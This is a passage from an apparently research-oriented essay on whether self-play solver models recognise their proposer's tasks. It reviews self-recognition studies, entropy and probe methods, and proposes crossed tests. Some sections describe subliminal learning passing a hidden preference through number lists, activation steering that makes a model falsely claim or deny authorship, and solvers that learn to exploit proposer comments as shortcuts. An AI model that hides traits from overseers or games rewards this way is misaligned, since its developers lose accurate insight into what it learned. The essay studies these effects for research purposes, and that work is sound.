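| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
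| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.93 across all 14 pairings they tested. Claude Haiku seems to recognise its own work when paired with DeepSeek and to mistake GPT-5's work for its own, but the only difference between the two cases is which program is longer. GPT-5 was a partial exception, because it seemed to rely on documentation and scored near chance against models that documented their code as thoroughly as it did.

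They then stripped out comments, descriptions and type annotations, and gave local variables generic names. Ten of the twelve results they re-tested fell to between 44% and 58%, none reliably different from chance, and the other two followed a remaining difference in length. A trained classifier could still separate most of the pairs, so the programs carried traces of their authors that the models didn't use when asked.

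This is probably the closest evidence for a loop like *Absolute Zero*. It suggests that a solver asked who wrote a puzzle would rely heavily on comments and length. The solver would have one disadvantage compared with these models, because it never gets a second puzzle to compare with the first.

Length also explains part of an earlier success. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B Instruct could pick its own text from a pair in most cases. When they trimmed every text to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its own text from another model's, but could usually still tell it from a human's. Results therefore depend heavily on whether the other text was written by a human or a model. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still measures self-recognition by having a model choose between an original text and a continuation. A model can pass that test by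 recognising machine writing in general, which is level 2 rather than level 3.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the base version of Llama, which had no training as an assistant. They showed each model one text at a time, asked whether it had written it, and counted how often the model gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to a human's. The assistant version did so 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the base version 48.5% to 50.3%. Many self-play solvers start as base models, so results from commercial assistants may overstate what these solvers could do.

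A score well below 50% can also show that a model distinguishes between the texts. On some untrimmed pairs, the base model's own summaries were longer, and it attributed them to another writer because of their length. Barkhordar and Thapa found a similar pattern when they asked models which of two programs a named model had written. On two pairs of author models, every model tested scored below chance, because it could separate the styles but matched them to the wrong names.

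### Default answers about identity

A model can also base its answer on general assumptions about which models write which kinds of text. In the ten-way test by Bai and colleagues, GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses for the shorter texts and 97.7% for the longer ones. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. In their written reasoning, the models often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and attributed any text that seemed good to them.

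GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name because it had no record of that model's release. It also once attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written that text, and it used "not merely" more than any other model. When asked who it was, GLM answered "Claude" half the time. Telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written the text made little difference.

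Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, reached a more positive conclusion. They asked models from five families to name the family behind a single text, and many identified their own with over 90% accuracy. But the GPT family's F1 score for recognising itself on maths solutions was only 0.37. F1 combines the share of a model's "GPT" answers that are right with the share of GPT texts that it finds:

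$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Two of the nine models tested were GPT models. If each model supplied the same number of solutions, always answering "GPT" would have a precision of 2/9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.36. So the high accuracy may mostly reflect a model's tendency to name its own model family.

They also found that models correctly identified 33.8% of author models released before their own training data ended and 14.9% of newer ones. This suggests that a solver would struggle to recognise a proposer by name. The proposer's weights change throughout self-play, so nothing about its current version can have been in the solver's original training data.

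A model may not recognise everything its own weights produce as its own writing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries, about 30 from each source. The probability it gave was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. The probability was similarly high for summaries by its base model. It dropped to 0.05 for summaries the same network had written when instructed to be a pirate, but was 0.89 for those written when instructed to be a librarian.

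The model seems to be recognising the voice of a standard assistant more than its own work. Changing the persona of the model answering the question also changed the result. When told to be a pirate, it identified summaries written under a dragon persona as its own with a probability of 0.97, but with the personas swapped the probability was only 0.30. A solver might likewise fail to identify a puzzle as its own when the same network wrote it under the proposer's instructions.

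### Teaching a model to recognise itself

Training can raise the scores, but what the model learns depends on the examples. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and two open models on 2,000 pairs of summaries, one by the model itself and one by Claude. They say their method doesn't depend on whether success reflects self-knowledge. A model could do well without self-knowledge by learning to reject summaries in Claude's style.

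They were mainly interested in models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In most cases, that training also reduced self-recognition accuracy to about chance. The ability may be fragile, so a solver tested before self-play should be tested again afterwards.

*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raised accuracy on single texts without retraining the models. Average accuracy for three models with about 8 billion parameters rose from between 39% and 49% to between 66% and 88%. The method identifies the author by comparing the model's internal activity with stored examples of each kind of text, then edits that activity to produce the matching answer. Most of the improvement comes from the method's identification of the author. The result shows that information about the author was present inside the model, but not that the model could have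 used it unaided.

None of this training resembles self-play, which never rewards a solver for identifying a task's author. Scores above 90% show that a model can learn the distinction from labelled pairs, but not that it would learn this by solving a proposer's tasks.

### Asking who wrote a task

No published test seems to have asked a model who wrote a question or problem. Davidson and colleagues had models write security questions, but asked them only who had written the answers. They found that models were no better at recognising their own answers when they had also written the question.

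In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), students took a similar test, guessing whether multiple-choice exam questions came from their instructor or a language model. Two groups tended to be right and a third tended to be wrong. The students also scored better on the human-written questions, so difficulty could have been a clue. They also knew their instructor's phrasing, which the machine-written questions were not written to imitate. A solver in a closed loop has no familiar human author to compare with.

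Tasks are also usually short, which probably matters, though the evidence is mixed. On an exercise that called for one-sentence answers, Leinonen and Denny's detector labelled 30.4% of GPT-4o's baseline answers and 66.7% of the students' answers as machine-written. Yet Llama 3.1 70B did well on single sentences in the experiment by G., and the models in *Know Thyself?* did no better on longer texts. A short program may reveal more about its author than a short sentence, because the author also chooses names, comments and structure, unless the loop's instructions fix those too.

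Missing context could be a bigger obstacle. Ackerman and Panickssery, like Barkhordar and Thapa, showed the model the original assignment along with the text, so it could consider what it would have written. For a puzzle, the equivalent is the instructions given to the proposer, which the solver never sees. A task is also an instruction, so a model that finds one in the user's message may just solve it instead of saying who wrote it.

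A direct test for a self-play solver could run as follows:

1. Take tasks from the proposer, from the same model asked for ordinary exercises, from a second model with the proposer's instructions, and from people. Match their format, topic, length and difficulty as for the classifier.
2. Quote one task at a time in a fresh conversation. Ask whether a language model wrote it and, in a separate conversation, whether the solver itself did. Run both questions with and without the proposer's instructions.
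3. Record the probability of "yes" as well as the reply, and report the AUROC, the balanced accuracy and how often the solver says yes to each source.
4. Ask a control question in the same form, such as whether the program contains a loop. If a base model can't answer that, its replies about authorship mean little.
5. Score simple rules, such as "the proposer wrote it if it has comments", and the trained classifier on the same tasks.

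The question in step 2 needs care. If the proposer and solver have separate weights, as in *R-Zero*, the correct answer to "did you write this?" is "no" for every task. Asking the solver to pick the author from a list of models doesn't work either, because the proposer has no name. A researcher could show the solver a few labelled tasks from each source and ask which source wrote the next one, but the solver might then be learning the difference from those examples.

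The sample also has to be large enough to detect a small effect. With 400 tasks, half of them the proposer's, a solver that guessed at random would score between about 45% and 55% in 19 tests out of 20. Near-duplicates shrink the effective sample, so a loop as repetitive as *R-Zero* would need more tasks.

If the classifier scored well and the solver scored near chance, the solver couldn't use the traces when asked. It might still respond to them in ways that its answers don't show. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), for instance, reports that models make more confident predictions after reading their own text than after reading another model's.

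## Detecting recognition that the model does not report

When Barkhordar and Thapa asked GPT-5 whether it had written each of 1,668 programs, it never answered yes. But a language model also computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) at every position in a text it reads or writes. The solver's probabilities, and the internal activity behind them, might differ between a proposer's tasks and other tasks even if its answers don't.

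### Entropy and surprise

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token. Surprise measures how unlikely it had considered the token that actually came:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v, \qquad S = -\ln p_{\text{actual}}$$

The unit of both is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Suppose a solver has read as far as `return` in a puzzle and allows for only three continuations:

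| Probabilities of `kept`, `result`, `numbers` | Entropy | Surprise at `kept` | Surprise at `numbers` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 4.61 |

If a model samples the next token from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities. An author with different habits will often produce higher average surprise. But an author who always chose the model's most likely token would produce lower average surprise than the model's own writing does, so low surprise alone can't identify an author.

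### Five models reading one another's text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, measured entropy in five assistants with 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. The models answered the same 20 questions, such as what causes thunder and lightning. Each model then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn, where its own reply would normally go.

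Each of the five models was least uncertain when reading its own answers, so the result can't be explained simply by one model's answers being easier to predict. If Llama's answers had been easier to predict, for example, all five models would have been least uncertain when reading them.

The effect grows with model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters were no less uncertain on their own text than on other models' text, while those with about 70 billion were 0.1 to 0.4 nats less uncertain on their own. The effect also depends on training, since the base version of Llama showed almost no difference.

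In self-play, however, the solver usually receives the proposer's task in the user's turn. Llama 3.1 70B was still less uncertain on its own answers when they appeared in the user's turn, but by a smaller margin than in the assistant's turn. The range of 0.1 to 0.4 nats covers both turns and plain text without chat formatting, so the figure for the user's turn may be near the low end.

G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The table compares the model's entropy on its own text and on other models' text.

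| Stage | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No difference | No difference |
| After imitating example dialogues | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Lower, by slightly more | Lower, by clearly more |

Based on these results, a loop like *Absolute Zero* should show little or no effect at the start, because its solvers are small and many begin as base models. Self-play does resemble the last training stage in the table, reinforcement learning, which widened the gap in the user's turn. But OLMo had already gone through two other kinds of training, and the study didn't test a base model that went straight to reinforcement learning.

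Shared weights make the effect more plausible, because the solver is then reading text from its own network. But the proposer wrote that text under different instructions, which probably weakens the effect. When G. and Lindsey had Llama write under one persona and read under another, its entropy was higher than when the personas matched. In *R-Zero*, where the two models train separately, any advantage should also shrink as they become less alike.

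### Why a model's own text lowers its entropy

One explanation is that a model becomes more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens. To test this, G. and Lindsey held a passage fixed, added a single token of varying likelihood, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the model's next prediction. The change was roughly linear in how far the token's surprise differed from the entropy:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

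In the first row of the numerical example, $(S-H)/H$ is about −0.55 for `kept` and +1.9 for `numbers`. The expected token therefore makes the model more certain about what follows, and the unexpected one makes it less certain.

The slope $a$ was similar for the base model and the assistant. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero except at the start of an assistant's reply. It was strongly negative there, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. The experiment didn't include a user's turn.

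They then found patterns of internal activity that tracked how surprising the latest token was, and pushed the model's activity towards them. Pushing it towards the high-surprise patterns raised the entropy of the output, and pushing it towards the low-surprise ones lowered it. Doing the same with patterns that tracked entropy itself barely changed the output. So surprise is at least part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, because the base model responds to surprise in much the same way and yet doesn't favour its own text.

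### Explicit reports work differently

A model can sometimes also report that a text isn't its own. In another experiment, G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply for it with "Haggis is". They had warned the model that this might happen and asked it to judge afterwards whether it had. On five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had written the opening.

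They then replaced the model's stored activity for the question with its activity for a question specifically about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model reached its verdict by comparing the answer with what the question had led it to plan. Swapping only the patterns for entropy and surprise did not change the verdict, while swapping everything else reproduced the whole effect.

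In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made Claude Opus 4.1 reply with an out-of-place "bread", and the model later called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Lindsey stresses that such introspective abilities are highly unreliable.

A solver can't use this method on a task in the user's turn because it has no earlier plan to write the task that it could compare the task with. If the proposer and solver share weights, the proposer's plan existed in the same network, but in a separate conversation that the solver has no access to.

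### Familiarity without an author

A simpler explanation of the entropy results is that a model's own text is familiar to it, which requires no concept of an author. The causal role of surprise supports this explanation, since a network can respond to predictable text without representing where the text came from.

The best evidence that familiarity alone doesn't determine a model's answers about authorship comes from memorised text. In a follow-up, G. found that Llama 3.1 70B has very low entropy on famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, but assigns almost no probability to having written them. However, the model may have learned who wrote the Declaration, which it can't have done for a new puzzle. The result also shows that low entropy is a poor sign of authorship, because somebody else's text can produce it.

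G. found a closer link among 22 personas. The more uncertain the standard assistant was on a persona's summaries, relative to the persona's own uncertainty, the less readily it claimed them as its own (a correlation of −0.81). This result matches self-play better than most of the others because the summaries were in the user's message. However, familiarity could also explain the correlation, since a pirate's vocabulary, for example, is obviously unfamiliar to an assistant.

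After OLMo had learned to imitate dialogues, its own text in the user's turn made it more uncertain than other models' text did. Neither familiarity nor recognition easily explains this, because familiar text should be familiar in any turn, and a model that recognised its own writing should presumably recognise it there too. For now, familiarity is the better explanation of the entropy results, because it assumes less and none of them clearly requires recognition.

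### Reading authorship from internal activity

Entropy and surprise summarise a model's response to a text in one or two numbers. A researcher can instead train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that represent its internal activity at a given layer.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models write very short summaries of BBC news articles. They trained a probe for each model to distinguish its summaries from the BBC's own. They compared the probes with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprise. The table gives the AUROC of both methods, with and without the original prompt and article in context.

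| Model | Probe, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Probe, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

The last two columns matter most for self-play, because a solver never sees the proposer's instructions. Without the prompt, perplexity was close to useless for the Llama models. For Ministral it tended to indicate the wrong source, perhaps because the BBC summaries had been in its training data. The probes performed almost as well without the prompt, so the activations contain information about the source that perplexity doesn't capture.

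That information is mostly about machine writing in general. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 98.0% accurate when Llama had written the machine summaries and 98.7% accurate when Ministral had. The Ministral probe transferred less well, with 80.9% accuracy on summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the information may be specific to each model.

Zhou and colleagues tested the harder task of telling one model's text from another's. Their method, which also reads a model's activations, distinguished Qwen's text from human text with 99.5% accuracy, from ChatGPT's with 94.3%, and from Llama's with only 65.7%. Probes therefore provide much stronger evidence of level 2 recognition than of level 3.

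*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that even level 2 involves a concept of machine authorship. Laubrock probed six base models and their assistant versions on German texts written by people or by AI. On short chat messages, the typical probe had an AUROC of about 0.83 (converted from the sensitivity scores in the paper). A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached about 0.89, and a probe on the words' input representations, before the network had processed them, reached about 0.85.

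A probe can succeed because the texts use different words, and the activations of any network that reads those words will reflect the difference. The difference also changed with the kind of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to the chats, they ranked the human messages as more machine-like than the AI ones. A probe that had detected a general concept of AI authorship should have transferred better.

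When Laubrock asked the assistants directly, their answers were less accurate than the probes, with AUROCs from about 0.28 to 0.58 on the chats. Training as an assistant made the answers less accurate on average. In the entropy experiments, similar training created the difference between a model's own text and other text. The two studies used mostly different models and addressed different questions, but together they suggest that this training can make a model's probabilities reveal more about whether it wrote a text while making its answers less accurate.

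Researchers can also change a model's claims about authorship without making them more accurate. Ackerman and Panickssery found that shifting Llama 3 8B's activations along a particular direction made it claim every text as its own, including those written by humans, and that shifting them the opposite way made it deny writing any of them.

### Influence without recognition

A text can also influence a model that shows no sign of recognising its source. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a striking case called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

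1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love wolves, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, to produce the remaining replies, without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In one setting, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

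None of these steps requires the student to identify the teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's numbers, and because the two models started out identical, the same change also gives the student the teacher's preference. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teacher's instruction acts like a fixed vector added to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in the original experiments.

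Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, but it was far weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model (a small open model), 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in different orders, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

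The effect can also depend on a cue in the student's own prompt that has nothing to do with the teacher, which recognition wouldn't explain. Nief and colleagues trained one student with Qwen's default system message, "You are Qwen", in place. It mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with that message but only 12.9% of the time without it.

They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect by training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. It is unclear whether it would also occur in a larger model trained this way.

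Subliminal learning doesn't apply directly to self-play, because the student learns to write the teacher's text, whereas a solver reads the proposer's tasks and earns rewards for its own answers. When the proposer and solver share weights, the proposer can influence the solver much more simply, because every update to the proposer also changes the solver.

### Measuring a solver's uncertainty

Anyone with access to a solver's probabilities can check whether its own proposer's tasks are unusually familiar to it:

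1. Collect tasks from the proposer, from a second model with the same instructions, and from people. Match them as for the classifier that looks for traces, but prefer recent human tasks, because memorised ones would have very low entropy.
2. Show the solver each task in exactly the prompt it gets during training. If the task normally appears in the user's turn, measure it there.
3. Average the entropy and the surprise over the tokens of the task. Leave out anything the format dictates, such as `def f(`.
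4. Have a third model, which wrote none of the tasks, read them as well.

The third model is needed because tasks of equal difficulty can still differ in how predictable their text is. Let $H_{\text{solver}}(\text{own})$ be the solver's average entropy on its proposer's tasks and $H_{\text{solver}}(\text{other})$ its average on the second model's, with the same notation for the third model. The solver's own-proposer advantage is then:

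$$[H_{\text{solver}}(\text{other}) - H_{\text{solver}}(\text{own})] - [H_{\text{third}}(\text{other}) - H_{\text{third}}(\text{own})]$$

Suppose the solver averages 0.80 nats on the second model's tasks and 0.60 on its own proposer's, while the third model averages 0.75 and 0.70. The proposer's tasks are 0.05 nats easier to predict even for the third model, which has no connection to either author, so the solver's advantage is 0.20 − 0.05, or 0.15 nats.

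Repeating the calculation with the human tasks in place of the second model's helps to interpret the result. An advantage over human tasks but not over the second model's would suggest that the solver is used to machine-written puzzles in general. The margin of error can be estimated by resampling whole tasks rather than individual tokens and keeping near-duplicates together.

A positive advantage still counts only as level 1. To look beyond that, a researcher could pair each of the proposer's tasks with one from the second model that is equally predictable for the solver, then train a probe on the solver's activations to identify which model wrote each task. The word-count classifier should be given the same pairs. If it does as well as the probe, the difference between the tasks may lie entirely in their wording.

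## Testing whether training teaches a solver its proposer's habits

A proposer's tasks can be unusually predictable to its solver without the solver being any better at answering them. To test whether the solver relies on the proposer's habits, a researcher has to compare scores, allowing for the solver's ability and the tasks' difficulty.

### Why a solver might learn a shortcut

Training reinforces the use of any trace that helps a solver predict the answer. In one common method, the solver attempts each task several times, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the above-average ones more likely.

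Suppose proposer A's comments describe its code correctly 90% of the time, and a small solver gets 60% of puzzles right by tracing the code line by line. On A's puzzles, trusting the comments earns an average reward of 0.9 and tracing the code earns 0.6, so training pushes the solver towards trusting comments. If proposer B's comments are right only half the time, the same habit lowers the solver's score on B's puzzles from 60% to 50%. The solver can acquire this habit without representing A or any other author.

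A self-play loop may also correct such habits. Once the solver relies on comments, a proposer that happens to write a few false ones will usually get a higher reward for them, because the solver gets those puzzles wrong, and training will make it write more. A proposer that isn't being trained can't adapt in this way, so a solver that practises on a fixed set of tasks is more likely to keep its shortcuts.

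### The crossed test

In a crossed test, every solver attempts tasks from every proposer. The simplest version starts with two copies of one model. One copy trains on tasks from proposer A and the other on tasks from proposer B, and then both attempt new tasks from each proposer. Here are some invented results:

| | Tasks from A | Tasks from B |
|---|---|---|
| Solver trained with A | 70% | 60% |
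| Solver trained with B | 61% | 69% |

The solver trained with A scores 10 points higher on A's tasks than on B's, while the solver trained with B scores 8 points lower on A's tasks than on B's. The gap between those two differences is called the interaction:

$$(70 - 60) - (61 - 69) = 18 \text{ points}$$

To see why this removes skill and difficulty, write the score of solver $i$ on tasks from proposer $j$ as

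$$y_{ij} = m + s_i + d_j + f_{ij}$$

where $m$ is a constant, $s_i$ is the solver's general skill, $d_j$ is how easy the proposer's tasks are, and $f_{ij}$ is any special fit between the two. In the sum $y_{AA} - y_{AB} - y_{BA} + y_{BB}$, everything except the fit cancels out. If B's tasks were 20 points harder, for instance, both scores in that column would fall by 20 and the interaction would still be 18.

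In the same results, the solvers average 69.5% correct on their own proposer's tasks and 60.5% on the other's. This own-proposer advantage of 9 points is half the interaction. It can also be calculated for more than two proposers if there is one solver for each, because every solver and proposer then has equal weight in both averages.

The two solvers are identical before training, so they have the same expected scores and the interaction starts at zero. Any later interaction beyond chance comes from training.

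The test needs a fairly large sample. With 100 tasks from each proposer, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about ±19 points, which is larger than the effect. With 400 tasks from each, it is about ±9 points. These margins cover only chance variation in which tasks are sampled. Two training runs with the same proposer can also turn out differently, so the test needs several solvers trained with each proposer.

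Percentages can also produce an interaction when there is no special fit between a solver and an author's tasks. Suppose a strong solver gets 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, and a weak solver gets 88% and 47%. If the weak solver trained with the author of the easy tasks, the interaction is 88 + 70 − 95 − 47, or 16 points. But the odds of success are about eight times higher on the easy tasks for both solvers, and the interaction appears only because the strong solver has less room to improve. Repeating the calculation with the logarithm of the odds is safest, and it brings this interaction to roughly zero. The interaction in the 18-point example remains, since the odds of success on A's tasks are about 1.6 times those on B's for one solver and 0.7 times for the other.

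### What has to match

An interaction would show that each solver had learned something particular to its own proposer's tasks, but what it learned could be ordinary subject knowledge. If A writes mostly about geometry and B mostly about probability, the solver trained with A will get better at geometry. The two proposers' tasks therefore need the same mix of topics, in both training and testing. They should also be equally difficult for the starting model, and both solvers need the same amount of training.

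The test tasks have to be new in substance as well as wording. Otherwise, in a loop as repetitive as the one in *R-Zero*, a solver could do well just by remembering calculations.

The answers have to come from an independent source, such as a code interpreter. A majority vote like the one in *R-Zero* would give full marks to a solver that always made the same mistake.

In live self-play, the proposer has trained on the solver's failures, so A's tasks may target weaknesses that only A's solver has. This would lower that solver's score on them and could cancel out the benefit of a useful habit, so the interaction might be zero even though both effects are present. It would be cleaner to freeze both proposers first and give each solver a fixed set of their tasks. A researcher could then repeat the test with solvers from live loops to see how much the proposer's adaptation changes the result.

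If the interaction remains after all this, the most likely cause is that each solver relies on its proposer's traces, such as reliable comments or a favourite kind of trap. That would be only familiarity, level 1 of the five levels of recognition. An interaction of zero would not rule out the higher levels either, because a solver might be able to say which tasks came from A without solving them any better.

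### Models answering their own questions

No published study appears to have run this test on self-play solvers or asked them whether they recognise their proposer. The nearest results come from benchmarks in which several models write questions and answer one another's. Those models weren't trained on any particular author's questions, so the results show only what advantage a model has on its own questions before such training.

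Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, had 19 model configurations write 30 maths problems each. A verifier model threw out 11 of the 570 problems as badly posed. Every model attempted all the problems except its own, so the benchmark can't reveal an own-author advantage. Its statistical model wouldn't detect one either. It estimates a skill $s_m$ for each solver and a difficulty $d_p$ for each problem, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

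$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_m - d_p)}}$$

The existing data could still give a partial answer. Several models took part twice, with high and low reasoning effort, so Gemini 3.1 Pro on low effort attempted the problems it had written on high effort. Adding a term to the formula for such pairs would show whether a model does unusually well on problems it wrote at the other effort setting.

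*MathDuels* shows why a crossed test has to separate a solver's skill from the difficulty of the problems. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, and the other models solved 62.9% of them on average. Grok 4.20 was a good solver but wrote the easiest problems. *League of LLMs* (2025) found a similar split in programming, where o3-mini did well on other models' questions but wrote some of the easiest.

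*You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for models' scores on questions they wrote themselves. Eight models wrote five-option multiple-choice questions about sarcastic or playful comments on Chinese social media. People checked the questions and answers before all eight models attempted them. The last column of the table is a simple average of the published scores.

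| Model | Own questions | Other models' questions | Other models on its questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 97% | 63% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 72% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 96% | 81% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32% | 63% | 70% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 88% | 66% | 68% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 81% | 72% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 73% | 45% |

Seven of the eight models did better on their own questions than on other models' questions. This comparison alone would be misleading for Qwen, whose questions were easy for every model. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns of a similar mistake with models that grade text, since a model may give its own work higher marks because that work is better. Averaging over the whole set avoids this problem. The models scored 81.0% on their own questions and 68.3% on the others, an own-author advantage of about 13 points. Without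 Kimi, which did far worse on its own questions than any other model did, the advantage is about 19 points.

That is larger than the 9 points in the invented example, and none of these models trained on the questions. But the advantage needn't come from style. The model that wrote a question also drafted its answer, and if it misread a comment and the human reviewers missed the error, it would probably misread the comment the same way again. It also wrote all five options, and might be able to tell which one it had meant to be correct. When Hong and colleagues removed the surrounding conversation, average accuracy fell from 68.7% to 29.6%, so other models can infer little from the options alone. These averages exclude each model's own questions. Running the same check on those questions would show whether models can recognise their own right answers.

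Some of the results are also odd. Four models scored exactly 88.65% on GPT's questions, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen was the best solver overall. The advantage is big enough to take seriously, but another benchmark is needed to confirm its size.

### How much of the advantage comes from style

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, tried to divide the advantage into its causes. Seven models each generated a maths benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark. To allow for difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy $a$ by the average accuracy $\bar{a}$ of the reference models on the same benchmark, then compared the result with a human-written one:

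$$\text{self-bias} = \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{own}}} - \frac{a_{\text{human}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{human}}}$$

The average self-bias in maths was 0.103. At that level, a model that was exactly average on the human-written benchmark would score about 66% on its own benchmark if the average score there was 60%.

The researchers then changed one factor at a time, using OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators wherever the experiment required new wording or answers.

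| Possible cause | What the models attempted | Maths | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions, marked against the model's own answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human questions that the model had reworded | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Full self-bias | The model's own questions and answers | 0.103 | 0.058 |

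The three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. Wrong answers matter most. Yuan and colleagues put their share at 67% in maths and 80% in language understanding. In one example from *MathDuels*, Kimi K2.5 wrote a counting problem and gave the answer as 199. The correct answer was 98, and 16 of the models that attempted the problem got it right. If Kimi had also marked the test, its own wrong answer would have counted as correct.

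The effect of style is small, at about 2% of an average score in maths and less than 1% in language understanding. This effect is the most directly relevant to a loop like *Absolute Zero*, where the interpreter supplies the answers. However, a solver that trains on thousands of tasks in one style might become much more dependent on it.

A model's style may matter more when its texts are repetitive. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts that all three then translated. A scoring model unrelated to the three judged the translations, so writer and translator had no answer key to share. For texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, which the models write less well than English, Gemini ranked 0.17 places higher on its own texts than on the others', GPT 0.24 and Claude 0.09 (not statistically significant).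 For English texts the effect was close to zero.

The researchers trace the difference to repetition. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated the same phrases many times, and models translated their own garbled texts better than other models did. All three models also had a smaller advantage on the 50 most varied of their texts than on the 50 most repetitive. Repetitive texts may also be worse in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but the result fits the explanation.

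A self-play proposer writes mostly in Python or English, which these models know well, so its solver might gain little advantage of this kind at first. But Li and colleagues found that the proposer's tasks can become repetitive during training, which might increase the advantage.

### Scores on tests from outside the loop

A solver that learned only its proposer's habits shouldn't get better at questions the proposer didn't write, but self-play solvers often do. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a separate proposer and solver from the same base model. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the solver's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 45% to 67%. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* also describes strong gains on tasks outside the training domain, but notes that their causes are poorly understood.

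A 22-point gain is hard to explain by habits that work on only one proposer's tasks. Some of it might still come from something other than better reasoning, such as learning to finish an answer in the expected format or recalling public problems from the original training data. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which training on corrupted rewards activated memory-based shortcuts.

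A solver can improve in general and pick up its proposer's habits at the same time. Adding human-written tasks to the crossed test would help to tell the two apart. If the solvers trained with A and B both gained 20 points on the human tasks and still had an 18-point interaction on A's and B's tasks, they would have learned their proposers' habits on top of a general skill. If each solver gained only on its own proposer's tasks, most of what it learned would be specific to those tasks. A single benchmark score before and after training can't distinguish these outcomes.

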